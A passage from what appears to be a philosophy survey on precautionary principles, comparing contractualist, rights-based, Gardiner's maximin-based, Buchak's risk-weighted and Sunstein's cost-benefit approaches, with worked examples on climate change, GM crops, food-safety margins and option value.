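The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also takes individuals seriously. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million mild inconveniences do not together outweigh one death. Followers of Scanlon disagree about whether to judge an objection by the risk a person faces beforehand or by the harm that results.

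Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. *Ex ante* contractualism, which compares people's complaints before anyone is injured, permits air travel, because each of these people can complain only of a tiny risk, while travellers would certainly lose a great deal if flying were banned. *Ex post* contractualism, which compares complaints after the event, seems to forbid flying. By then about ten people will have been injured, and the chance that nobody is injured is below one in 20,000. Whoever the injured turn out to be, their complaint is stronger than any traveller's.

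Most people would find a ban absurd, which favours the earlier standpoint. Endörfer objects to how that standpoint would treat someone who is then injured, such as Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to a piece of debris. If Jeb's only complaint was about a one in a million risk, he seems entitled only to compensation for that risk, which is one dollar if the arm is valued at $1 million. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that the later standpoint can explain why Jeb is owed compensation for his actual injury. The later standpoint also becomes less prohibitive once the principle under discussion includes proper compensation.

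Endörfer is right that a dollar is not enough, but his alternative is less suited to catastrophes. He treats a harm as foreseeable if the risk and the number of people exposed make it likely that somebody will suffer it. Otherwise, he allows that the complaint may be discounted. Suppose the same ten million people faced a one in a million chance of a single accident that would kill them all. Each person's risk would be no lower and the injury would be worse, but almost certainly nobody would be hurt. The harm would no longer be foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, so the after-the-event view could be more lenient towards a possible catastrophe than towards ten scattered injuries, which is the opposite of what a supporter of precaution would want.

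### Dangers that people can control

Steigleder tries to solve the exemption problem by weighing two rights. He holds that people have a right not to be exposed by others to relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, since a general ban would restrict their freedom too much. He therefore separates "F-risks", which are generally permitted for the sake of freedom, from "W-risks", which are generally forbidden for the sake of well-being.

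A danger is an F-risk if it will normally cause no harm and the possible harm is moderate or almost fully compensable. Steigleder's example is drinking coffee over a borrowed book, which is acceptable if the reader can replace the book, but not if it is a first edition with a personal dedication to the owner's grandfather. Graver dangers to single individuals can also be F-risks if the person creating them keeps them under control. Steigleder counts careful driving as such a risk, so he does not need to show that every pedestrian benefits from it.

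Everything else is a W-risk and needs a special justification. Imposing a W-risk can be justified if the people exposed have given informed consent, if more important rights are at stake, as when someone endangers another person's property to save a life, or if the danger belongs to a social practice that protects everyone from greater dangers. In the last case, society must insure those who are harmed. Steigleder does not allow a society to endanger one group merely to make others safer.

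This scheme depends heavily on what "control" means. A careful driver can still have a brake failure, and among thousands of careful drivers, several will. If control means only that each driver can be fairly confident of avoiding an accident, Steigleder has in effect reintroduced a probability threshold. But he treats a potential catastrophe, a danger that could affect a great many people, as a W-risk even if it appears controllable, and he would rather precautions against it turn out too strong than too weak. His definition of risk also covers dangers of unknown probability.

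### Risk as abnormality

Smith thinks earlier writers went wrong by measuring risk only as probability. He compares making toast with a version of Russian roulette in which there is one bullet among 100,000 six-chamber revolvers. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is one in 600,000, and adding more revolvers could bring it below the risk from a toaster. It would still be wrong to play, and a bystander may use force to stop it, but nobody may use force to stop a neighbour from making toast.

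McCarthy accepts that both acts infringe the neighbour's rights. He avoids paralysis by holding that a weak right gives way to a sufficiently good reason, and he condemns the roulette because the player intends to impose a risk. Smith objects that rights mean little if a wish for toast is enough to override one. He also imagines a player who only wants breakfast and has been offered toast in return for playing. This player has no wish to endanger the neighbour, but the act is hardly better.

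Smith suggests that the real difference is how much explanation the neighbour's death would need. If the neighbour were shot, nobody would ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was as normal as any other. If the neighbour died because of a toaster, people would look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or a broken alarm. Smith ranks possible outcomes by how abnormal they are, meaning how much special explanation they would require. On his view, people have a right against actions that could harm them even if nothing sufficiently abnormal happened.

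This separates toast from roulette however many revolvers there are. It can also explain why the river is worse than the pond if people downstream ordinarily use the water and some of them would ordinarily swallow a harmful dose. The landowner then infringes a million rights by using the river and only one by using the pond. But suppose there is a high fence along the river, and anyone who gets hurt must have climbed it. Harm is now abnormal for each person, so dumping the chemical there may infringe no rights, even if so many people live nearby that the chance of at least one victim is still about 63%. Smith accepts this, and says that people who think the river is always worse must appeal to something other than individual rights.

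Smith's account is attractive for precaution because it doesn't require a probability. People can often tell that an accident would require a string of failures without knowing how likely those failures are. Its weakness is that many catastrophes do require a string of failures. The explosion at Chernobyl required a lot of explanation, including a flawed reactor design and operators who had disabled safety systems. Smith's right might therefore offer little protection to people near a reactor, even where such failures were quite likely. He leaves room for a second right against high probabilities of harm, but this would help only where someone can estimate them. With an untried technology, people may not know which outcomes would be abnormal either.

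### Who imposes the danger

Maximin takes no account of where a danger comes from or who bears it. In the chemical plant example, the worst outcome is an accident that costs each person downwind about 5,000, so someone who follows maximin rejects the plant with or without the payment. They would reject it even if all 100 residents had read the safety reports and voted in favour. Under Hansson's criterion, the residents' gain and agreement can make the risk of the same accident acceptable.

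The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose an epidemic might kill a million people, and researchers could prevent it by secretly testing a vaccine on a remote village, where the test might kill a thousand. Maximin favours the test because its worst case is a thousand deaths rather than a million. Hansson's criterion counts against the test if the villagers have no say and are too isolated to catch the disease. Steigleder is less absolute. He thinks that in an emergency a very good chance of saving many people may justify a smaller risk to others, but he would not accept this as a permanent practice.

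Advanced AI raises the same questions on a larger scale. If it could cause a worldwide catastrophe, its developers would be endangering billions of people, most of whom live in countries with little authority over those developers. Even if the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right that people alive today stand to gain from the technology, that meets only part of Hansson's test. The gains would also have to be shared fairly, and the people exposed would need some influence over what the developers do. Using an AI product is weak evidence of consent to the danger, because someone who refused to use it would be just as exposed.

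Asking billions of people for individual consent is impossible, and giving each a veto would also block precautions, since halting a technology can leave some people worse off. Steigleder recognises a version of this difficulty. He prefers to err towards precautions that are too strong, except when the precautions themselves carry a risk of catastrophe, a case he leaves aside.

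## Gardiner's core precautionary principle, from 2006

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions for maximin to decide how much a society should give up to avoid a disaster whose probability nobody knows. Critics had complained that precautionary principles were either too weak to require anything or so strong that they forbade everything. Gardiner looked for circumstances in which strong precaution is plainly reasonable, and defended the principle in those cases.

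Gardiner began with a choice between two offers. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second offer because its worst outcome is better. If good records showed that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, plenty of people would accept the first offer. Without such records, accepting it looks reckless, since the extra $50 matters little and being shot matters a great deal.

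These are Rawls's three conditions, and Gardiner held that together they are sufficient for precaution, though he did not claim that they are necessary. Critics had called precaution extreme. Gardiner replied that if someone knew nothing reliable about the chance of disaster and had little to gain, running the risk might seem "foolhardy" and therefore the extreme option.

The three conditions still leave a gap, because a suspicious person can imagine that the second offer is a trick and also ends with a bullet. The two worst outcomes are then the same, and maximin no longer favours either offer. Gardiner therefore added a requirement to his core precautionary principle, so that precaution is warranted when the Rawlsian conditions hold and the threats considered are realistic. He admitted that he had no principled way of telling realistic threats from unrealistic ones.

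Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, credits Gardiner with avoiding the paradox that strong precautionary principles can forbid both taking an action and failing to take it. Regulators who follow Gardiner compare the worst outcomes of all the options, so they normally have an option left to choose. But they have to be able to rank those outcomes, and Clarke points out that people may not agree whether extreme warming is worse than extreme famine.

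According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner's everyday example was buying insurance. Bishop had used the same comparison for endangered species. Insurance fits the conditions on gains and outcomes well but the condition on probabilities badly, because insurers set premiums from records of past losses.

### Climate change, condition by condition

Gardiner thought climate change met all three Rawlsian conditions. The climate system is so complex that nobody could reliably predict how much damage warming would do, when it would happen or who would suffer it. The damage was likely to be large and might be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would be expensive in absolute terms, but economists said the world economy could manage it, and the cost was small compared with the possible damage.

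The first condition is met less fully than it was in 2006. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, a narrower range than the 2 to 4.5°C in its 2007 report. The uncertainty about average warming is now closer to being bounded. It is still much harder to put numbers on the damage that warming would do, or on the point at which an ice sheet might collapse. Few people in this debate dispute that the worst outcomes would be unacceptable.

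The condition on gains is the contested one. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) argues that supporters of precaution have badly underestimated how much it would require people to give up. Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement produces 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 27% from generating electricity, and fertiliser made from ammonia feeds billions of people. The paper also describes a dilemma for poor countries. A government that doubts whether rich countries will cut their emissions may reasonably decide that its people's best protection against a hotter climate is to grow richer, perhaps by burning domestic coal. If every such government did so, the result would be catastrophic. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that climate policy has to weigh several possible catastrophes against one another, which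 a rule aimed at preventing only one of them cannot do. Steigleder himself had earlier judged the 2°C target much as supporters of precaution do.

Their argument is strong against the idea that the world could decarbonise quickly at little cost, but weaker against particular measures. Solar panels have become far cheaper since 2006, so a sunny country that builds a solar farm instead of a new coal plant may give up very little, even after paying for a way to supply power at night. A country that shuts its steelworks gives up a lot. Gardiner's condition can therefore hold for the solar farm and fail for the steelworks closure, which suggests applying his principle to individual measures instead of to "climate policy" as a whole.

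In 2019, the philosopher Eugen Pissarskoi raised a different problem, that both options may have catastrophic outcomes. He considered a policy of holding greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide, twice the pre-industrial level. In one model with a very sensitive climate, that still led to 11°C of warming. Returning to the pre-industrial 280 parts per million would take so much land and water that it could cause hunger, social conflict and even nuclear war. If either policy could end civilisation, maximin gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Pissarskoi broke the tie by asking which disaster people could still stop once it had begun. He chose 280 parts per million because he thought people could influence social conflict better than a runaway climate. Steigleder and colleagues reply that a single outlying model does not verify that such warming is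 possible, and that people might find it easier to cool the planet artificially than to contain a spreading conflict.

### Genetically modified crops

Gardiner thought people could also make a reasonable case that his conditions held for genetically modified crops. The condition that people care little about the possible gains seems not to hold, because supporters of the crops promised secure food for the whole world. Gardiner answered that opponents say the crops are unlikely to deliver food security, or that people could achieve it in other ways. He took both claims as arguments that the condition holds.

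Clarke finds this implausible, because people who work so hard to show that the crops won't provide food security, and that other methods will, evidently care a great deal about food security.

He is right about what the opponents value, but the condition concerns gains above the guaranteed minimum. If ordinary crops can feed everyone just as well, the gain from modified ones is small, however much people value food. Gardiner's reading therefore works for the claim about other methods, but less well for the claim that the crops are unlikely to succeed, which is a judgement of probability. Someone who dismisses the benefits on that basis can hardly refuse to consider the probability of the harms.

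The application to genetically modified crops looks much weaker now. Farmers have grown them commercially on a large scale since the mid-1990s. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found nothing to substantiate the fear that food from them was less safe than other food. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, still argued for severe limits, on the grounds that modified organisms pose a risk of global harm, whereas the harm from nuclear energy is comparatively limited and better understood. Decades of safe use are less reassuring about a rare ecological disaster than about everyday effects on health. Even so, there is much less uncertainty than there was, and people who are short of food would gain a lot from a cheap, nutritious supply.

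### Is the principle trivial?

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the principle is trivial, because a society should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if it can do so at almost no cost. People asked to pay $1 to escape a danger of unknown probability might as well pay it. In most real policy disputes, though, removing the danger costs a good deal and may create new dangers.

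The principle does rule out some choices, though. Take the choice from the discussion of Rawls between a cautious option worth 50 and a risky one that yields 51 if all goes well and −950 if it does not. Someone who maximises expected utility and has a hunch that the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand will take the risk, because its expected value is about 50.9. A follower of Gardiner will choose the cautious option, because a hunch is not a reliable probability. The principle also counts against putting off even cheap measures until scientists have proved that the harm will come, as real officials have done. The encyclopedia reports that Gardiner expected people to go on disagreeing about climate policy. He thought they would disagree about whether his conditions hold, which is at least a clearer dispute than one about what precaution means.

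In 2011 the philosopher Greg Bognar objected that the principle is redundant in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, an article whose title comes from Harsanyi's attack on Rawls. Bognar argued that when Gardiner's conditions hold, people can reach the same decision by treating the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility, a method that also covers cases where the conditions fail. In the example above, the risky option then averages −449.5, far worse than the cautious one.

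The two methods agree there, because with a tiny gain and a huge loss almost any probabilities favour caution. Bognar's alternative is less reliable in the further cases it is meant to cover. If the possible gain rises to 1,000, the risky option yields 1,050 or −950, which averages 50 and makes the choice a tie. Listing two kinds of disaster lowers the average to −283, while listing two kinds of success raises it to 383. Gardiner's principle gives no answer in this case, and the answer from Bognar's method depends, as with the farmer's drought, on how people divide up the possibilities.

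### Few cases, and perhaps no core

Clarke mainly objects that the principle applies to far fewer cases than supporters of precaution have in mind. They usually invoke precaution when the gains do matter, and argue that society should forgo them anyway. Gardiner can reply that he only meant to identify a core, leaving others to defend precaution elsewhere on other grounds. This is a fair defence of the principle's truth, but a weaker defence of its usefulness, because regulators need most help with the cases the principle leaves out.

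Mariam Thalos also disputes whether there is a core at all. Gardiner claimed that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases of precaution. In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), Thalos answers that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better. She adds that such practices can't be ranked as weaker or stronger than one another, so it makes little sense to place Gardiner's principle in the middle of a scale, as he wanted to do. A captain, for example, may keep well clear of a charted rock, slow down in fog and carry more fuel than the voyage needs. These precautions guard against different things, and none of them requires the captain to compare the worst outcomes of two options.

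The objection shows that "core" is the wrong word for Gardiner's principle, but not that precaution is unwarranted where his conditions hold. Those conditions can be sufficient for precaution even if most good precautions have some other basis. Thalos has some support in the wider literature, as the philosopher Daniel Steel calls precaution "notoriously difficult to define" in his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

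### Loosening the condition on gains

Since the condition on gains excludes so many cases, defenders have reason to relax it. The simplest way is to drop it and follow maximin even when caution means giving up large gains, but this brings back maximin's old defect, that a society would turn down any benefit, however large, to avoid a slightly worse worst case. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, presents this as a dilemma. Limiting maximin to cases where the differences between the better outcomes are unimportant rules out most real policies, while applying it more widely requires people to ignore differences that plainly matter.

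The economist Jonathan Aldred proposed a subtler change in 2013. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. A regulator can then care a great deal about cheap energy and still apply the principle. This widens its scope considerably, but anyone who accepts it must deny that a large enough benefit can justify accepting such a danger. Stewart found the same of even a mild precautionary rule. Refusing every trade may be defensible when the danger is human extinction, but is harder to justify for a flood that would kill thousands, since societies accept such dangers to live in fertile valleys.

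A third possibility is to judge the gain relative to the loss. Gardiner came close to this when he called the costs of climate policy manageable in relation to the damage it might prevent. Suppose a precaution costs 100 and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs 10,000 more than the precaution. Taking the risk has the higher expected utility only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. If nobody can show that it is, the precaution is reasonable even though 100 is more than a trifle. If the precaution costs 1,000 and the disaster still costs 10,000 more than the precaution, the threshold rises to about 9%, and it is much easier to show that the chance of disaster is below 9%.

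This version makes the principle useful again and keeps a good reason for caution. But the argument now depends on how the cost of precaution compares with the loss and which probabilities the evidence can rule out, as well as on the worst outcome. Maximin then contributes very little to the argument, and it becomes natural to look for a rule that handles the trade-off explicitly.

### Hartzell-Nichols on catastrophes

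Lauren Hartzell-Nichols co-wrote the 2004 paper on the precautionary principle's lack of clarity, under the name Lauren Hartzell. She later gave up looking for one principle to cover every threat and argued for several, each suited to a different kind of threat. Her catastrophic precautionary principle applies only to threats that could severely harm many millions of people, and she attached eight conditions to it. Steigleder and colleagues trace its framework to the philosopher Henry Shue.

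One condition in Shue's framework replaces the test of realism with a more definite test. People must understand the mechanism that would cause the catastrophe, and the circumstances in which it operates must be building up, but nobody has to know the catastrophe's probability. Global warming meets this condition because physicists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat and the gases are accumulating. A trick offer that secretly ends with a bullet doesn't meet it. Shue's framework also requires that the costs of prevention not be excessive given the size of the possible loss, which is the relative version of the condition on gains.

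The precaution must also not create a new threat of catastrophe. In 2012 Hartzell-Nichols applied this condition to proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. She argued that any form of the technique that itself threatens catastrophe is not an appropriate precaution against climate change, and that research into the technique is precautionary only if it helps find out whether safer forms exist.

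The restriction avoids trading one disaster for another, but it can rule out every response available to a society. If rapid decarbonisation could cause mass hunger, as Steigleder and colleagues fear, it is not an appropriate precaution. The restriction rules out even a response that would replace a grave threat with a much smaller one, which leaves the original danger in place.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

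Buchak replaces the precautionary principle with a general theory of choice. She argues that utilities and probabilities do not settle what a rational person should do, because people also differ in how they weigh worse outcomes against better ones. Her example is a choice between music school and law school. Success in music has a utility of 10 and a 10% chance, success in law has a utility of 1 and a 99% chance, and failure at either has a utility of 0. Expected utility is 1 for music school and 0.99 for law school, so the standard theory favours music school by a small margin. Buchak thinks a cautious person can reasonably disagree, especially with only one life to live.

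To calculate risk-weighted expected utility, order an option's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n

The worst outcome counts in full, because the person will get at least that much. The formula weights each improvement on it by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p², so a 10% chance gets a weight of only 1%.

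With r(p) = p², music school is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and law school is worth 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98. Law school would still rank higher if success in music had a utility of 90. But the calculation always includes the better outcomes. If the chance of success in music were 98%, music school would be worth 9.6, and Buchak says it would be unreasonable to choose law. Maximin is the limiting case in which r is zero for any chance short of certainty, and she rejects it as unreasonable for the same reason.

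She then applies the rule to an "industrious" policy that leaves emissions alone and a "precautionary" one that limits them. She assigns 6°C of warming an illustrative utility of −10,000 for future people under either policy. The last two columns follow from her numbers.

| Policy | Chance of 6°C of warming | Utility without it | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
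| Industrious | 5% | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Precautionary | 1% | 0 | −100 | −248 |

Someone maximising expected utility chooses the industrious policy, and a sufficiently cautious person chooses the precautionary one. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because their worst outcomes are the same. If its followers broke the tie by comparing the next worst outcomes, they would choose the industrious policy, which gives 500 rather than 0. Gardiner's principle has the same problem, because a precaution that only makes disaster less likely does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

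Buchak's rule also limits how much a society should give up for precaution. The precautionary policy means giving up 500 if severe warming does not happen. Under expected utility, the policy would be worth adopting only if this sacrifice were below about 421. A cautious society with r(p) = p^2.5 would accept a sacrifice of up to about 1,086 for the same protection, roughly two and a half times as much.

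The choice of r matters, and Buchak proposes that people deciding for others whose attitudes they do not know should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, a driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Future people can't give permission, so policy should treat them as very cautious. She tentatively suggests that the limit of reasonable caution is to give the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, which is close to r(p) = p^2.5. She admits that she cannot explain why someone harmed by a gamble may complain when someone denied a good gamble may not.

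Her rule also needs probabilities, and she leaves open how to apply it when they are imprecise. A range of estimates can be enough. If the precautionary policy carries a 1% chance of severe warming, the calculation favours it whenever the industrious policy's chance is above about 2.9%, so forecasters whose estimates of that chance range from 4% to 20% would all recommend precaution. If they could not estimate the chance at all, the formula could not be used, and Gardiner's principle was meant for that kind of deep uncertainty.

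## Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle and margins of safety, from 2005

Sunstein came to this subject as an opponent of the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003) argued that its strong versions paralyse regulators, because almost anything they do, including regulating, creates some danger. He thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people fear whatever comes readily to mind, forget to ask how likely it is and ignore the side effects of the rules they favour. For example, a strict limit on arsenic in tap water could make the water so expensive that some rural households drill their own wells, which nobody tests.

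Sunstein still thought precautions make sense, and two years later he tried to rebuild the principle in his book *Laws of Fear*. In the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), he proposed separate treatment for catastrophes, irreversible harms, and lesser risks that still give special reason for concern.

Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle holds that regulators may act against the worst case when catastrophic risks cannot be given probabilities. He wrote that regulators in that position "might well do best to follow maximin". He thought this gave one reason for aggressive measures against global warming, since scientists could not put probabilities on its worst outcomes. Elsewhere he wanted regulators to pay close attention to costs and benefits. Unlike Gardiner's principle, Sunstein's has no condition about gains in its wording, and much of his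 later work concerns how far cost should limit it.

A reviewer in the Catholic magazine America complained that the book sided with industry by reserving precaution for potentially catastrophic pollution. Ordinary toxins also kill people, and regulators can protect people from them before anyone fully understands how they work. For risks of that kind, Sunstein proposed a margin of safety.

### The price of a margin

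A margin of safety is protection beyond what the best estimate of a danger requires, and it means giving up something else. In the best-known example, from toxicology, regulators since the 1950s have commonly set limits for chemicals in food by taking the highest daily dose that did animals no observed harm and dividing it by 100. By convention, one factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate up to 50 milligrams of a preservative per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult.

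Suppose researchers later find that people are about four times as sensitive to this preservative as rats, and that the most sensitive people are three times as sensitive as the average person. Dividing by 12 would then be enough, and the limit would be about 4.2. If regulators kept the limit at 0.5, it would be about eight times as strict as the best estimate requires.

That protection costs consumers money because food with less preservative spoils sooner. Suppose dividing by 12 costs them 1 million a year in wasted food, dividing by 100 costs 5 million and dividing by 1,000 costs 60 million. Going from 12 to 100 costs another 4 million and protects people if the toxicologists are wrong by a factor of eight. Going from 100 to 1,000 costs another 55 million and helps only if they are wrong by more than that. A government could reasonably require a factor of 100 but not 1,000. It would also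 have to consider that a wide margin of safety against one danger can reduce the margin against another, since some moulds on spoiled food are poisonous.

The US Clean Air Act requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety", and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets them. The ruling protects the standards from industry lobbying over costs. But a larger margin nearly always gives a little more protection, so it is hard to say when a margin is adequate without considering how much it would cost to increase it further.

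### Stronger and weaker versions

Sunstein developed increasingly demanding versions of the anti-catastrophe principle in two 2006 papers, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* and *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. Suppose a new virus has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 50 million people, and a government values preventing a death at $10 million.

Under the most modest version, regulators need only take the expected loss seriously. Here it is 5,000 deaths a year, so the government should be willing to spend up to $50 billion a year to remove the danger. A somewhat stronger version adds the knock-on effects of such a disaster, such as failing hospitals, collapsing trade and widespread panic. If these doubled the loss, the limit would be $100 billion a year. A more demanding version allows for risk aversion, so a government may pay more than the expected loss, as homeowners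 do when they insure against fire. The most demanding version applies when nobody can estimate the probability, assumed here to be one in 10,000. Regulators then can't calculate any of these amounts and may turn to maximin.

Sunstein gave three reasons for adopting a principle of this kind. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits come long after they leave office. And some dangers involve uncertainty rather than risk. Only the last reason supports maximin. The first problem can be remedied by calculating expected utility correctly, which already gives a catastrophe its full weight, and the second by acting as soon as that calculation favours it. Much of what Sunstein calls precaution is therefore compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and applies even where the probabilities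 are well known.

### Paying to keep a choice open

For irreversible harms, Sunstein borrowed the idea of an option from finance. An option is a right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and investors pay for that right even though they may never use it. In 1974 Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, had shown that leaving a natural area undeveloped has a similar value when people expect to learn more about it.

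Suppose a town can drain a wetland for farmland worth 100. Keeping the wetland is worth 180 if it protects the town from floods and nothing if it doesn't. A survey will show in a year whether it does, but farmland delayed by a year is worth only 90.

| | Wetland protects the town | Wetland is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 100 | 100 |
| Never drain | 180 | 0 |
| Wait for the survey | 180 | 90 |

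If the two states are equally likely, draining now is worth 100, never draining is worth 90, and waiting is worth 135. A town that ignored the survey would drain the wetland, although waiting is worth 35 more. The option to wait also makes the exact probability less important. Never draining is better than draining now only if the chance that the wetland protects the town is above about 56%, but waiting is better than draining now if that chance is above 11%. A council that knows only that the chance is between 20% and 60% therefore has good reason to wait.

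Maximin does not support waiting. The worst outcomes are 100 for draining now and 90 for waiting, so a council following the rule would drain the wetland at once. Option value is a separate argument for precaution, and it depends on the council learning something useful before it has to decide. If the survey would never settle the question, waiting would only lose a year's crops.

Precautions can be irreversible too, as Sunstein acknowledged. Suppose a flood barrier has an unrecoverable cost of 100 and an even chance of preventing damage of 240 or none at all. Building now has an expected value of 20. Waiting until scientists know how far the sea will rise, and building only if the barrier is needed, has an expected value of 70 minus any expected damage in the meantime, so waiting is better unless that damage is above 50. Irreversibility therefore favours whichever option is easier to change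 later, which may be the riskier one. It supports precaution most strongly when a harm is permanent and the money spent on preventing it is modest or partly recoverable.

### When maximin is attractive

Fifteen years after *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein was considerably less enthusiastic about the rule. In *Maximin* (2020), he called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. He found it attractive in four situations:

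1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that their expected cost may justify eliminating them.
3. The probability distribution has a "fat tail", which Sunstein describes as making very bad outcomes more likely than merely bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Where the worst cases are likely enough or bad enough to justify action on their expected cost, maximin adds nothing, because cost-benefit analysis would reach the same conclusion. Fat tails can also fit into an expected utility calculation, although they make it much harder. (Statisticians usually use the term in a weaker sense, to mean that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.) Of the items on the list, only the lack of probabilities requires a different kind of rule. Sunstein adds that the difficulty with fat tails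 or missing probabilities is that eliminating the danger may also be very costly, and may even eliminate what he calls "miracles", extraordinarily large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. A regulator who gives special weight to the worst outcome therefore needs a reason for not treating the best outcome similarly.

### Deciding with missing numbers

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, from 2024, Sunstein looked for ways to choose when probabilities are unknown. He turned first to break-even analysis, which works out how large a benefit or probability would have to be to justify a cost. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so regulators should adopt the rule without needing a more precise estimate. Similarly, they should not ban a technology that costs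 society $500 million if its benefits are at least $600 million.

Regulators can apply break-even analysis to probabilities too, judging only whether the chance of disaster is above the break-even point, as the farmer did with drought. Sunstein (2015) conceded in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* that the method falls short of full cost-benefit analysis, because people use it when important figures are missing, but he still considered it a test of whether a measure improves welfare. It is only a partial answer to critics of his reliance on costs and benefits. A review essay on *Laws of Fear*, *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, had already accepted his attack on precaution but argued that his proposals left problems with cost-benefit analysis unsolved.

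Break-even analysis is inconclusive when the range of possible harm is too wide. If a technology yields $900 million and might cause anything from no damage to human extinction, the harm could fall above or below the break-even point. Sunstein suggests that regulators should then ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He had made a similar point in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), where he urged officials to consider the losses from precautions as well as from inaction.

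To show how the questions work, he compares two options with no known probabilities:

| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | −5 |
| Option 2 | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favours option 1. If a drop from −5 to −6 is trivial and a rise from 10 to 15 matters a great deal, giving up the extra 5 to avoid the drop makes little sense. Maximin becomes much more attractive if the drop is a matter of life and death. Sunstein also imagines a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein thinks the regulator could reasonably ignore so small a loss, and might even follow maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome.

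Duke and Sunstein (2022), in *Freerolls and binds*, described situations like these with a term from poker, the freeroll, in which a player can win something but cannot lose. In his 2024 article, Sunstein describes the cases Rawls had in mind as negative freerolls, in which people can lose a great deal and gain nothing that matters to them. Few regulatory disputes are that simple, which is why he dismissed the narrow case for maximin as trivial. His two questions extend that case to situations where caution means giving up something that matters.

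He describes this as a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It needs numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another, and he concedes that these may be missing when, for example, a government compares deaths in a pandemic with the damage from controlling it. He does not address a second difficulty, which is that comparing a gain of 5 with a loss of 1 suggests option 2 only if the two deserve similar weight. The principle of insufficient reason assumes that they do, but Sunstein rejects that principle as arbitrary. The best defence of his method is that it amounts to break-even analysis. If both best cases occur in one state and both worst cases in the other, option 2 has the higher expected utility unless the chance of the bad state is above 83%. If its worst case were −600 instead of −6, that threshold would fall to 0.8%. A regulator who cannot give a probability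 may still be confident that the chance is below 83%, but much less confident that it is below 0.8%.

### Many hazards and one budget

Sunstein also imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards at once, all with unknown probabilities. It faces an equal number of lesser hazards, with known probabilities from 1% to 90%. Some of these are extremely bad, but none is catastrophic. The society can eliminate any hazard, but at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it spends heavily on the potential catastrophes and may have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event with a 90% chance of happening. Continuing to follow the rule could be enough to make the society poor.

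Suppose a society faces 20 potential catastrophes, each of which costs 50 to eliminate, and has 100 to spend. It can eliminate two, but if any one of them would end everything, the remaining 18 leave the worst case as bad as before. Maximin applied to the whole budget therefore gives no reason to spend the money this way. Applying it to each hazard separately would require spending 1,000, which the society does not have.

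Defenders of precaution can reply that real societies do not face so many serious hazards, or that they should start with those that cost least to remove. Both replies are reasonable, but they require judgements about which hazards are serious and what they cost to remove. Sunstein prefers a floor against the very worst outcomes, like the one most groups chose in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments.

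### How rare is pure uncertainty?

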